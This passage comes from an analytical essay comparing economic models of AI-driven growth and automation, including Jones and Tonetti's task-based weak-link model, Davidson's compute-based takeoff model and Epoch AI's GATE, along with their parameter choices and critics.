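| 95 percent of all costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

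Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work's share of GDP at a third by assuming that it earns half of labour income, which is about two thirds of GDP. They report the gain at σ = 0.3 as 18 percent, although the formula gives 19. Spread over 20 years, this gain would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a figure of 19 percent, taken from Charles Jones's recent essay, if AI replaces cognitive labour and that labour is half of all inputs. The match is a coincidence, because replacing inputs that make up half of all costs gives 19 percent only if σ is about 0.2, and gives 35 percent if σ is 0.3.

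The formula also shows why Jones expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. With σ at 0.3, doubling output requires unlimited machine work on tasks that make up 80 percent of costs, and a tenfold increase requires it on tasks that make up 99.5 percent.

### When people move to the remaining tasks

The formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so it omits whatever the replaced workers do next. In the cloth workshop, this would mean that 50 spinners stay idle and output stays at 50 pieces a day, whereas output would double if the spinners learned to weave.

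Davidson includes this gain in a simplified economy that has no capital. If AI automates half of the tasks and everyone moves to the other half, output doubles, as in the ten-task factory. If AI then does its own tasks without limit, output rises by up to another four times, for a total of eight. In general, automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies output by at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} = \frac{1}{1-f} \times \left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

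The last factor is Jones and Tonetti's formula, because the share of tasks equals the share of costs when labour is the only input and all tasks are equally important. The extra factor, 1/(1 − f), comes from people moving to the remaining tasks.

Davidson's eightfold gain assumes a σ of two thirds. With σ at 0.3, output can rise to at most about 2.7 times its original level, including a factor of two from workers moving to the tasks machines don't do. Moving workers also reduces the automation needed for a large gain. With σ at 0.3, output can double once machines do 38 percent of tasks and rise tenfold once they do 80 percent. If no workers move, the same gains require 80 and 99.5 percent.

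A real economy also needs buildings and equipment, which limit how much the extra workers can add. Davidson's full model includes this capital. Moving workers still has a large effect in Jones and Tonetti's cognitive-work example. If cognitive labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of costs, and every cognitive worker moves to the other labour tasks and is as productive there as the people already doing them, labour on those tasks doubles while capital stays the same. With σ at 0.3, output then rises by 48 percent, compared with 19 percent if the workers don't move.

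This is generous, because an accountant cannot become an electrician as easily as a cotton spinner became a weaver. The 19 percent is closer to what would happen if AI arrived much faster than people could retrain. The 48 percent also excludes the extra machines that a richer economy would build, so the long-run figure could be higher.

### How well tasks substitute for one another

These gains depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti support their value of 0.3 with three recent estimates of the broader elasticity between capital and labour:

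- A 2022 meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, which combined many earlier studies, arrived at 0.3. The average published estimate was about 0.9, and most of the difference came from correcting for publication bias and for the studies' methods.
- Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021.
- Alwyn Young estimated 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025, using a production function that also included materials and other purchased inputs.

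These estimates are upper limits on σ, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks to machines. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of renting machines. If σ is 0.3 and machines and people keep their current tasks, firms use about 3 percent more capital per worker. Automating a few more tasks might add another 2 percent, and an economist who sees only the totals would measure an elasticity of 0.5.

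Gechert's figure would therefore put σ below 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval's are consistent with 0.5 or more. Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3 is reasonable, but so is a higher value that more than doubles the gain from unlimited cognitive work.

The estimates also come from fairly small changes in relative prices, whereas the formula for the maximum gain assumes that some tasks become free. A constant σ cannot capture how substitution might change at such extreme prices. Firms might find substitutes they would never otherwise look for, or they might find the last bit of human work harder to replace than anything before it.

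Computers, whose price has changed much more, provide a check on σ. The fall in their income share since 2000, after a rise from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, supports a σ below one but is weaker evidence that σ is as low as 0.3.

Suppose computing became 10 percent cheaper each year, relative to everything else, for 23 years after 2000. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share of income would have fallen from 4.3 to 0.8 percent. The actual fall, to 3.0 percent, would fit a σ of about 0.85. But computers also took over new tasks in those years, which raised their share, so the true σ should be lower than 0.85. How much lower depends on how many tasks they took over, which we cannot work out from the income share alone.

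### Aiming research at the bottleneck

Critics have also questioned whether tasks that resisted earlier machines will resist AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real companies would direct research toward whatever was holding them back, because that research would be the most profitable.

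In the cotton industry, scarce weavers became expensive, and inventors built the power loom to replace them. But weaving was hard to mechanize despite the strong incentives. Cheap machine-spun yarn had flooded the market in the 1780s, yet power looms still wove only about 5 percent of cotton cloth in 1815.

Firms have always had this incentive, so the automation rate since 1950, about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, already reflects decades of research aimed at replacing expensive labour. Expecting a much higher rate means believing that AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove, not only that people will try harder. Coey suggests that it does, because AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Jones responds to such hopes with the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military's research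 agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

### AI as extra workers

Coey also proposes treating AI as digital labour, a third input alongside machines and people:

$$Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i + \psi_{di}D_i$$

Here D<sub>i</sub> is the number of digital workers on task i and ψ<sub>di</sub> is how much of the task each one can do. Investment could increase the number of digital workers far faster than the human population grows, which would ease the labour shortage.

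In this equation, digital workers are perfect substitutes for people within a task, but so are machines in the original model, so calling AI "labour" changes little by itself. The new assumption is about ψ<sub>di</sub>, which measures how good digital workers are at each task. If they are good at every task people still do, no human weak links remain and growth can explode, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model under full automation. If they are good only at cognitive tasks, the maximum-gain formulas still apply, and a billion more digital workers would add little to output once cognitive work was plentiful.

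AI might also help people do the remaining tasks better without replacing them. Coey notes that Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as substitutes within each task, although many people use AI to help them with a task. If a few tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. AI tools that raised this rate to 3 percent would also raise long-run growth to 3 percent.

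Jones and Tonetti would usually split such joint work into separate tasks. A radiologist's job, for example, includes reading scans, but also other work that AI does not do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones observes that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, and attributes this to the job's other tasks. He expects pay to fall when AI can do all of a job's tasks, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

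Splitting jobs into tasks this way works well for radiologists. It is less convincing when a tool makes someone better at a step they still do themselves, as when an AI system helps an electrician find a fault sooner by suggesting where to look. Jones and Tonetti find almost no such improvement in the American data since 1950, but that result depends on their measured automation rate and on σ.

### Robots that can do the remaining tasks

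Jones and Tonetti list work they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In a July 2026 post, the blog Bayesian Investor predicts instead that by about 2030 AI will exceed human productivity at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires.

The post argues that AI learning now carries over from one task to another, so robots will not need a separate breakthrough for each kind of work. Training them for a particular job may be expensive, but the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. Jones and Tonetti also assume a long tail of tasks that machines take over slowly, but general-purpose robots could take over those tasks sooner.

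This is a strong objection because it doesn't require changing the model's structure. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines do everything. Something similar happened on a smaller scale on farms, which kept most of their horses until one tractor could do nearly all of the horses' jobs. But the general-purpose tractor took years to design even after its makers knew what farmers wanted, and a robot that can safely care for a patient is much harder to build. The 2030 date is a forecast about robots, and improving scores on cognitive tests are only indirect evidence for it.

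Bayesian Investor thinks that it disagrees with Jones about growth almost entirely because they expect such robots to arrive at different times. Experts more widely seem to disagree for a different reason. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

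The post also claims that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, and that later limits will come from things like energy. That is right if machines can produce more of every input, since robots could build power stations as well as factories. But σ still matters if any input is in fixed supply. For example, if land earned 5 percent of income and σ between land and everything else were 0.3, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output to only 3.6 times its current level. Land may be easier to replace than that, since taller buildings and indoor farms use less of it, but we can't tell how much easier from estimates based on capital and labour.

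## Models in which computing power drives automation

In the models described so far, economists either assume a pace of automation or estimate it from the past. Some AI forecasters instead try to derive it from the computing power that companies use to train AI. More computing power has generally produced more capable systems. If a certain amount is enough for AI to do a certain share of tasks, forecasters can use the expected growth in computing power to predict when those tasks could be automated.

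The best-known version is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson published in 2023. It extends a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with the brain and evolution to guess how much computing it would take to train AI that could transform the economy. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the work helps develop AI that can do the rest.

### One turn of the loop

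Davidson measures AI progress by the effective compute of the world's largest training run:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency of algorithms} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The unit is one arithmetic operation using the algorithms of 2020. The model runs through the same steps again and again:

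1. Multiply the three quantities to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Look up what share of cognitive tasks AI can do at that level. In Davidson's best guess, AI can do 20 percent of them at 10<sup>32</sup> operations and all of them at 10<sup>36</sup>.
3. Give those tasks to AI, move people to the remaining ones, and calculate how much the economy produces and how much research gets done on chips and algorithms.
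4. Improve chips and algorithms according to the research, and spend part of the extra output on more chips.
5. Return to the first step with a larger training run.

The third step uses a task-based production function with σ at two thirds. A shortage of physical equipment limits the gain in output, but unlimited AI could still raise research on chips about a hundredfold.

A shortage of chips for running AI rarely delays automation in the simulations, because training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the chips that exist when AI can first do every cognitive task could run about 10 trillion copies.

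Investment follows a fixed schedule. It grows at roughly its old pace until AI can do 6 percent of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake-up", and much faster afterwards.

### The gap between 20 and 100 percent

The length of a takeoff in this model depends on the effective-compute gap and on how fast effective compute grows. The gap is the amount of effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed to train AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, and he considers anything from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

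Davidson's evidence for the size of the gap is indirect. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. From using both, he guesses that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparing human brains suggests a much smaller gap. People whose brains are 10 percent larger score about 5 IQ points higher, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points, though this is an extreme extrapolation. A model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute to train, so this method gives a gap of about 100.

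If handing over part of a job is hard, AI may need to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it can do any part, which would make the gap small. But if the hardest tasks require training on problems that take weeks instead of seconds, the gap could exceed 100,000.

The brain comparison seems the weakest of these. People tend to be good and bad at roughly the same things, while AI can far surpass them at one task and fail at another. This unevenness would let AI take over some tasks long before the last one, which implies a wider gap than IQ scores suggest.

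### From eight years to three

Davidson first estimated how long the crossing would take if AI did not help with research. The table shows his continuously compounded growth rates after wake-up.

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 31 percent | 7 |
| Operations per dollar | 23 percent at first | 10 |
| World spending on AI chips | 22 percent | 10 |
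| Share of chips in the largest run | 72 percent, up to a limit | 3 |

Together these raise effective compute tenfold about every year and a half. Once the largest run can't take a larger share of the world's chips, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. Closing a gap of 10,000 requires four tenfold increases. The rising share of chips provides one and the other sources provide three, which takes about eight years.

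The full model includes more obstacles to research and investment, which lengthen the transition to 12 years. Adding AI's contributions to research and output shortens it to five.

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible, and the median time to cross the gap fell to three years. He excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research, which lowered the median gap to about 2,000 and the crossing time to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work cut the time by another year.

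Among simulations that reached full automation by 2100, the 10th and 90th percentiles for the crossing time were 0.8 and 12.5 years. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for full automation from about 10<sup>36</sup> operations to 10<sup>31</sup>, the median crossing took 1.7 years. His personal estimates also have a median of three years but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he allowed for sudden breakthroughs and for delays that the model omits.

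### Why the crossing speeds up without a jump

In Davidson's simulations, AI's help makes the crossing from 20 to 100 percent of tasks about 2.5 times faster, and a simple calculation could explain that number. When AI does a fraction f of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which speeds up research by a factor of at least 1/(1 − f). Suppose this is the only speed-up, and that without it the crossing would take 12 years at an even pace.

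| Share of tasks AI can do | Years without AI's help | Years with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 percent | 3 | 2.1 |
| 40 to 60 percent | 3 | 1.5 |
| 60 to 80 percent | 3 | 0.9 |
| 80 to 100 percent | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12 | 4.8 |

The speed-up grows smoothly from 1.25 times at the start to five times when AI can do 80 percent of tasks. Each step is shorter than the one before, and most of the saving comes late. The close match with the full model is partly luck, because the calculation ignores both the extra research that very large numbers of AI workers could do and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

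Output accelerates in a similar way. In the simulations, the median doubling time of the world economy falls from 21 years a decade before full automation to 8.4 years with five years left, 2.4 years with two left and 0.7 years with one left. Davidson considers this too fast because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

The *Takeoff speeds report* guesses that a couple of doublings of world output during the transition would each take only a third or a quarter as long as the doubling before. That is close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff in Christiano's test.

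### What the shape of the curve assumes

Davidson concludes that a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner, if the computing needed for full automation stays the same. Suppose AI needs 10<sup>36</sup> operations to do every task. If that is 10,000 times what it needs to do 20 percent of tasks, it can do 20 percent at 10<sup>32</sup> operations. If it is a million times as much, AI can do 20 percent at 10<sup>30</sup> operations, so it starts helping with research earlier.

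Critics have objected that this holds only if whatever makes the takeoff slow has no other effects. A shortage of good training data for the harder tasks, for example, could both slow the takeoff and delay full automation. In the model, a user can widen the gap without changing anything else, but in reality the causes of a wide gap may also affect investment or the usefulness of AI in research.

Critics also found a less visible assumption in the model's code, which sets the computing requirements for the easiest tasks using the gap between the requirements for automating 20 percent and 100 percent of tasks. If the hardest tasks turn out to need 1,000 times more computing than expected, while the requirement for 20 percent stays the same, the code lowers the requirement for the first 5 percent of tasks to about a tenth of what it was. Investors then start rapidly increasing their spending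 on AI about two and a half years earlier, even though there is no new evidence about easy tasks. In a modified version that leaves the easy tasks alone, the same change gives a takeoff of 11 years instead of about 8.6.

One argument for the original code is that if the harder tasks are spread over a wide range of difficulty, the easier ones may be too. That is a reasonable guess, but the example shows that the result depends on the shape of the whole curve, and there is even less evidence about that shape than about the gap.

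Davidson suggests that anyone who expects new tasks to appear should lower σ and raise the computing requirement to cover them. But the number of new tasks that appear before full automation depends on how long the takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to estimate.

### The 2023 inputs three years later

Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years. Most measurements in particular fields already suggested a doubling time of one to two years, but he expected slower progress on the algorithms needed for full automation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 AI models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. From this scale they estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

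Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after accounting for cheaper hardware.

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gain at 2023 scale, counted in factors of ten, to the switch to the transformer design that language models now use. The gain also depended heavily on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but the improvement for very small models may have been only 20-fold.

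With Davidson's other inputs unchanged, the eight years in the simple calculation shrink to about four at a threefold yearly rate and three at a sixfold rate, not counting any help from AI. This assumes that gains on existing tests carry over to the tasks AI cannot yet do, an assumption Davidson had reason to doubt.

Investment also grew faster than Davidson assumed. In 2023 he estimated spending on AI chips and software at tens of billions of dollars, and he expected world spending on AI chips to double every three years after wake-up, which comes around 2034 in his best-guess run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), those four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025 and is expected to reach $725 billion in 2026. The totals include buildings and some projects unrelated to AI, but a near-doubling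 in one year is much faster than Davidson's schedule.

Little of this computing power seems to go into any one training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high and that recent progress had come mostly from better algorithms.

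According to a 2023 estimate, the world's AI chips could perform at most about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations a year. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use less than a thousandth of that. Davidson expected the largest run to use about a tenth of the world's AI computing a few years after wake-up. Companies therefore still have room to increase the size of training runs rapidly, and such an increase shortens many of his simulated takeoffs.

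These figures can also be used to roughly check the computing requirements. The largest run Davidson knew of used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> is about 33 times larger, and four years of algorithms improving sixfold per year multiply that by another 1,300, for an effective compute of about 10<sup>29</sup>. In the best-guess settings, AI doesn't take over its first tasks until about 10<sup>30</sup>, yet by late 2026 the best system could complete 41 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

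Part of the difference may come from letting AI think longer about each problem. Davidson estimated that this could substitute for 10 to 1,000 times more training compute, and the top of that range would just reach his threshold for 20 percent of tasks. If longer thinking does not explain the whole difference, his requirement for the easier tasks was too high. Full automation is closer than he thought if the requirement was too high for all tasks, but if it was too high only for the easy ones, the gap between automating those and automating everything is wider and the takeoff should be slower. Evidence about what AI can do now does not settle which is right.

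AI's help with AI research still appears modest. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and progress also depends on computing power for experiments and on larger training runs. In the simple calculation above, a speed-up of 1.2 times corresponds to automating about a sixth of research.

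Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, but linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Advances like this can speed up progress even if the feedback loop is still weak.

### GATE lets investment respond

Davidson called his rules for investment "hacky", since nobody in the model decides whether spending on AI is worthwhile. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, an imaginary planner chooses how to divide each year's output among consumption, chips, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner also decides how much computing to use for training AI and how much for running it.

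The planner maximizes the value of people's consumption over all future years. Consumption counts for about 5 percent less with each year of delay, and an extra dollar counts for less as people get richer. Investing in AI means consuming less now in return for more later.

Output in GATE depends on labour tasks and capital:

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35} \qquad\qquad T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{-0.65}\,di\right)^{-1/0.65}$$

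K is capital, and A is a constant because GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI. T combines the amounts T<sub>i</sub> of all labour tasks. The exponent of −0.65 corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. On tasks that AI can do, T<sub>i</sub> is the number of people plus the number of "digital workers", which is how many human workers the AI running on those tasks could replace.

In the model, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start of 2025 and all of them once training reaches 10<sup>36.5</sup> operations. Above a threshold of roughly 10<sup>30.6</sup> operations, each tenfold increase in training adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. Longer thinking can replace part of the training. With the default settings, computing per task can increase up to 100,000-fold, and the full increase has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger.

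Chip factories take about two years to build, so GATE includes adjustment costs, which raise the price the planner pays for chips when expanding quickly. With the default settings, adding 50 percent to the world's stock of AI chips at a steady pace over a year costs almost four times the normal price, and adding 100 percent costs ten times as much. About 30 percent of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Hardware improvements apply only to newly bought chips, while better algorithms also make the chips already in use more productive.

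### Growth of 23 percent in 2027

Despite these costs, the default run produces extremely fast growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do 50 to 70 percent. Growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

The speed of automation matters more here than the share of tasks already automated. By the earlier formula, growth from people concentrating on fewer tasks equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. For this source alone to produce 20 percent growth, AI would have to take over about 8 percent of the remaining human tasks each year if capital keeps pace, or 12 percent if capital is fixed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automation rate in the United States has averaged 1.7 percent a year since 1950. GATE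 can reach the higher rates because its planner builds an enormous amount of computing power before AI generates much income from it.

In the default run, the planner invests 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Workers around the world earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, so even a very expensive programme could pay for itself if it brought full automation forward. The four large technology companies actually invested about a sixtieth of the planner's amount in 2025. World economic growth was still around 3 percent in 2026.

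Potlogea and Ho looked for obstacles missing from the model that might explain the difference. They first assumed that research is only a tenth as effective because firms cannot capture all of its benefits, but this hardly changed investment in 2025. They then gave the planner a 50 percent chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks, which cut investment to 15 percent of world output. When they also prevented people from moving to new tasks, growth still reached 12 percent a year by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

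The GATE paper takes the mismatch as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but says that it cannot fully explain the mismatch and that investors may see problems the model leaves out. That last possibility deserves more weight than the paper gives it. In the default run, the planner knows in advance that enough computing will automate everything, including physical work, and the model has no separate cost for the robots this would require. Real investors don't know whether enough computing will automate everything or what the robots would cost, and they also face possible regulation and taxes.

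Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and recommends using the model to study general patterns. Growth still rose with automation when Potlogea and Ho added obstacles to the model, but its default dates and amounts already look badly wrong.

### Too fast for economists, too slow for some AI researchers

Epoch AI asked outside reviewers to comment on GATE. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. The takeoff in the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the one he considered most likely. He spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper.

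GATE can be called too cautious even though it produces 23 percent growth within three years, because that boom comes mainly from spending on chips. Progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much money the planner spends on research, with no separate role for AI that does the research itself. Algorithmic efficiency also has a default ceiling of 10,000 times its 2025 level, which sixfold annual growth would reach in about five years. GATE therefore cannot show AI rapidly improving its own algorithms while the rest of the economy grows normally. Greenblatt also noted that the model sets aside no computing power for research experiments, which he believed used more than either training or useful work.

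In another review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model for separating improvements in chips from improvements in algorithms and for taking bottlenecks seriously. He disliked the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. He argued that it accumulates ideas, software and chips, and that the "workers" are programs people switch on and off.

Golub also wanted the model to include new tasks, and taxes or subsidies that change how much firms invest. The planner counts every benefit of research, whereas firms ignore the benefits and risks to others, such as the risk of accidents with dangerous weapons. So it is not obvious that firms do too little AI research, and slowing down might be good for society.

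His main worry about the forecasts was that they hold σ constant. An AI system that does routine work for an experienced professional makes that person more valuable, but a later system might supervise or replace the same professional. The GATE paper lists the constant σ as a limitation and cites the same research on it as Golub does.

The default value of σ is questionable even if σ is constant. Epoch AI based it on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that this elasticity should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. With their value of 0.3, the same automation rate would add a little over half as much growth as it does with the default. Potlogea and Ho report that much stronger bottlenecks do not usually prevent a large acceleration, but that is partly because the planner knows full automation is coming and keeps investing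 until it arrives.

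## Projections calibrated on past automation

Jones and Tonetti also project growth, but they base the pace of automation on American history since 1950 rather than computing power. They take the task model from their historical accounting, add a rule for how new ideas arise, and run it forward from 2020. In the March 2026 version, growth either rises slowly over generations or explodes before 2060, depending on which part of the past they extrapolate.

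### One stock of ideas

The model sums up all technology in a single number, the stock of ideas Q:

$$\psi_{ki} = Q^{\theta_k} f(i) \qquad\qquad \psi_\ell = Q^{\theta_\ell} \qquad\qquad g_Q \propto \frac{R}{Q^3}$$

The exponents θ<sub>k</sub> and θ<sub>ℓ</sub> set how much machines and people gain from new ideas. The term f(i) describes how well task i suits machines, and R is research spending. In the calibration for private business, 1 percent more ideas makes machines 4.1 percent more productive and people 0.5 percent more productive. Ideas initially grow 1 percent a year, so machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which matches the historical estimates.

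As machines improve, they match or undercut the cost of workers on more tasks. Machines take over those tasks, and output rises. A fixed share of output goes to research and another 20 percent to new machines, so as output grows, research produces more ideas, which improve the machines further. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. Research uses the same mix of human and machine tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research.

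Ideas also get harder to find. Because of the Q<sup>3</sup>, research spending has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent. Total output initially grows by about 3 percent a year (2 percent per person plus 1 percent from population growth), so the growth of ideas speeds up only if automation pushes output growth above that.

### How the list of tasks could end

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in 2023. Because the history of those tasks does not show what will happen to the last few, they simulate three possibilities.

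| Tasks left to people | Capital share | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | rises to 100 percent | explodes |
| Ever fewer, but never none | stays near 36 percent | steady or explosive |
| 3 percent for ever | falls to zero | falls to 0.5 percent a year |

The 0.5 percent in the last row is the rate at which people improve at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti set this rate by their own judgment.

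### Two versions of the future

In the slower calibration, AI is a continuation of past automation, and growth in output per person rises from 2.0 to 2.5 percent a year. The date given for this in the paper's introduction is 2075, but the simulated path seems to reach 2.5 percent around 2060. The earlier date fits better with the paper's result that income in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend.

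Some of this small acceleration comes from "other" productivity rather than automation. To match past growth, the model starts with a drag of 0.6 percent a year from this source, which Jones and Tonetti assume slowly fades to zero. The loss of that drag alone eventually raises growth by about 0.6 points. They do not report how much of the rise to 2.5 percent this change explains.

Growth figures would look the same under all three possibilities for about 75 years, so for most of this century nobody could use them to tell which is right. A task that machines can never do matters little until machines have taken over nearly everything else. If the human share falls by 1.7 percent a year, it takes about 109 years to drop from 19 to 3 percent, or somewhat less if automation speeds up.

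In the faster calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income in 2040 is 2.4 times its level on the old trend, and it becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

These dates assume that the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry in 2020, which did not happen. If it had, growth per person would have been about 5 percent by 2026. It makes more sense to read "2040" as 20 years after such a change begins.

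The projections have also moved with each draft.

| Version | Past continues: growth in 2040 and 2060 | Income above trend in 2060 | Computers everywhere: growth in 2030 and 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.8 and 2.4 percent | 19 percent | |
| March 2026 | 2.2 and 2.5 percent | 13 percent | 6.1 and 9.6 percent |
| May 2026 | 2.3 and 2.6 percent | 15 percent | 7.3 and 13.0 percent |

The January figures come from Jones and Tonetti's slides, in which growth started at only 1.4 percent and σ was 0.5. The May figures come from slides by Jones, who now calls the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The May figures were still current in July, when Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cited the 13 percent and gave the paper's σ as 0.2. Jones's essay on the same subject apparently uses 0.2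 too, judging by the 19 percent gain that Conversable Economist quotes from it.

Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.2 within about half a year, yet the slower projection hardly changed. A lower σ reduces the growth that automation can produce, but they recalibrate the model each time to fit the same history, which offsets much of the effect.

### Steady growth or explosion

When the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), the degree of dynamic increasing returns. If total output rises by 1 percent, research spending also rises by 1 percent, which eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. These ideas raise output per person by Φ percent through better machines, further automation and the extra capital that results.

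If Φ is 0.95, an extra 1 percent of output leads to another 0.95 percent, then 0.90, and the effect dies out. If Φ is 2, each round is twice as large as the one before, and growth explodes. Below one, growth in output per person settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}$$

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent, a Φ of two thirds gives 2 percent growth. Private business has a Φ of 0.95, which gives 19 percent. That is steady growth in the model's terms, but the economy takes centuries to get close to it. The computer calibration has a Φ of 2.06.

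Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate version that uses only observable quantities:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_\ell + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

The numerator is growth from people improving (g<sub>ℓ</sub>) plus growth from people concentrating on fewer tasks, where x is the automation rate. The denominator is current growth in total output. The ratio is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1, for private business and about 2 for computers, which have an automation rate of 4 percent.

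The private business economy is therefore very close to the boundary, and we cannot tell from the data which side it is on. If the true automation rate were half the estimate, Φ would be about 0.6 and long-run growth would be 1.3 percent. If σ were 0.5 and the automation rate were as estimated, Φ would be 1.3. In January, Jones and Tonetti reported a Φ of 1.40 and so predicted an explosion.

That makes little difference to anyone alive now. A rough formula puts the explosion 1/((Φ − 1)g) years away, where g is the initial growth rate as a fraction. This gave 178 years for the January version and gives 23 for the computer calibration, although the full simulation takes nearly 40. In a February talk, Jones and Tonetti suggested that such delays might give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and the dangers of AI.

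### Estimates for the next decade

A ten-year forecast can ignore the feedback loop between automation and growth. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. This method relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that in an efficient economy a small cost saving raises total factor productivity in proportion to the affected activity's share of the economy. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu gave the inputs as 4.6 percent of American tasks and a gain of about 14 percent on each. Multiplying them gives a rise in total factor productivity of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

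Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices the same year and, according to Jones and Tonetti, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. A gap this large is easy to produce because the formula multiplies its inputs. If AI affected 25 percent of tasks and saved 28 percent on each, the formula would give 7 percent over the decade.

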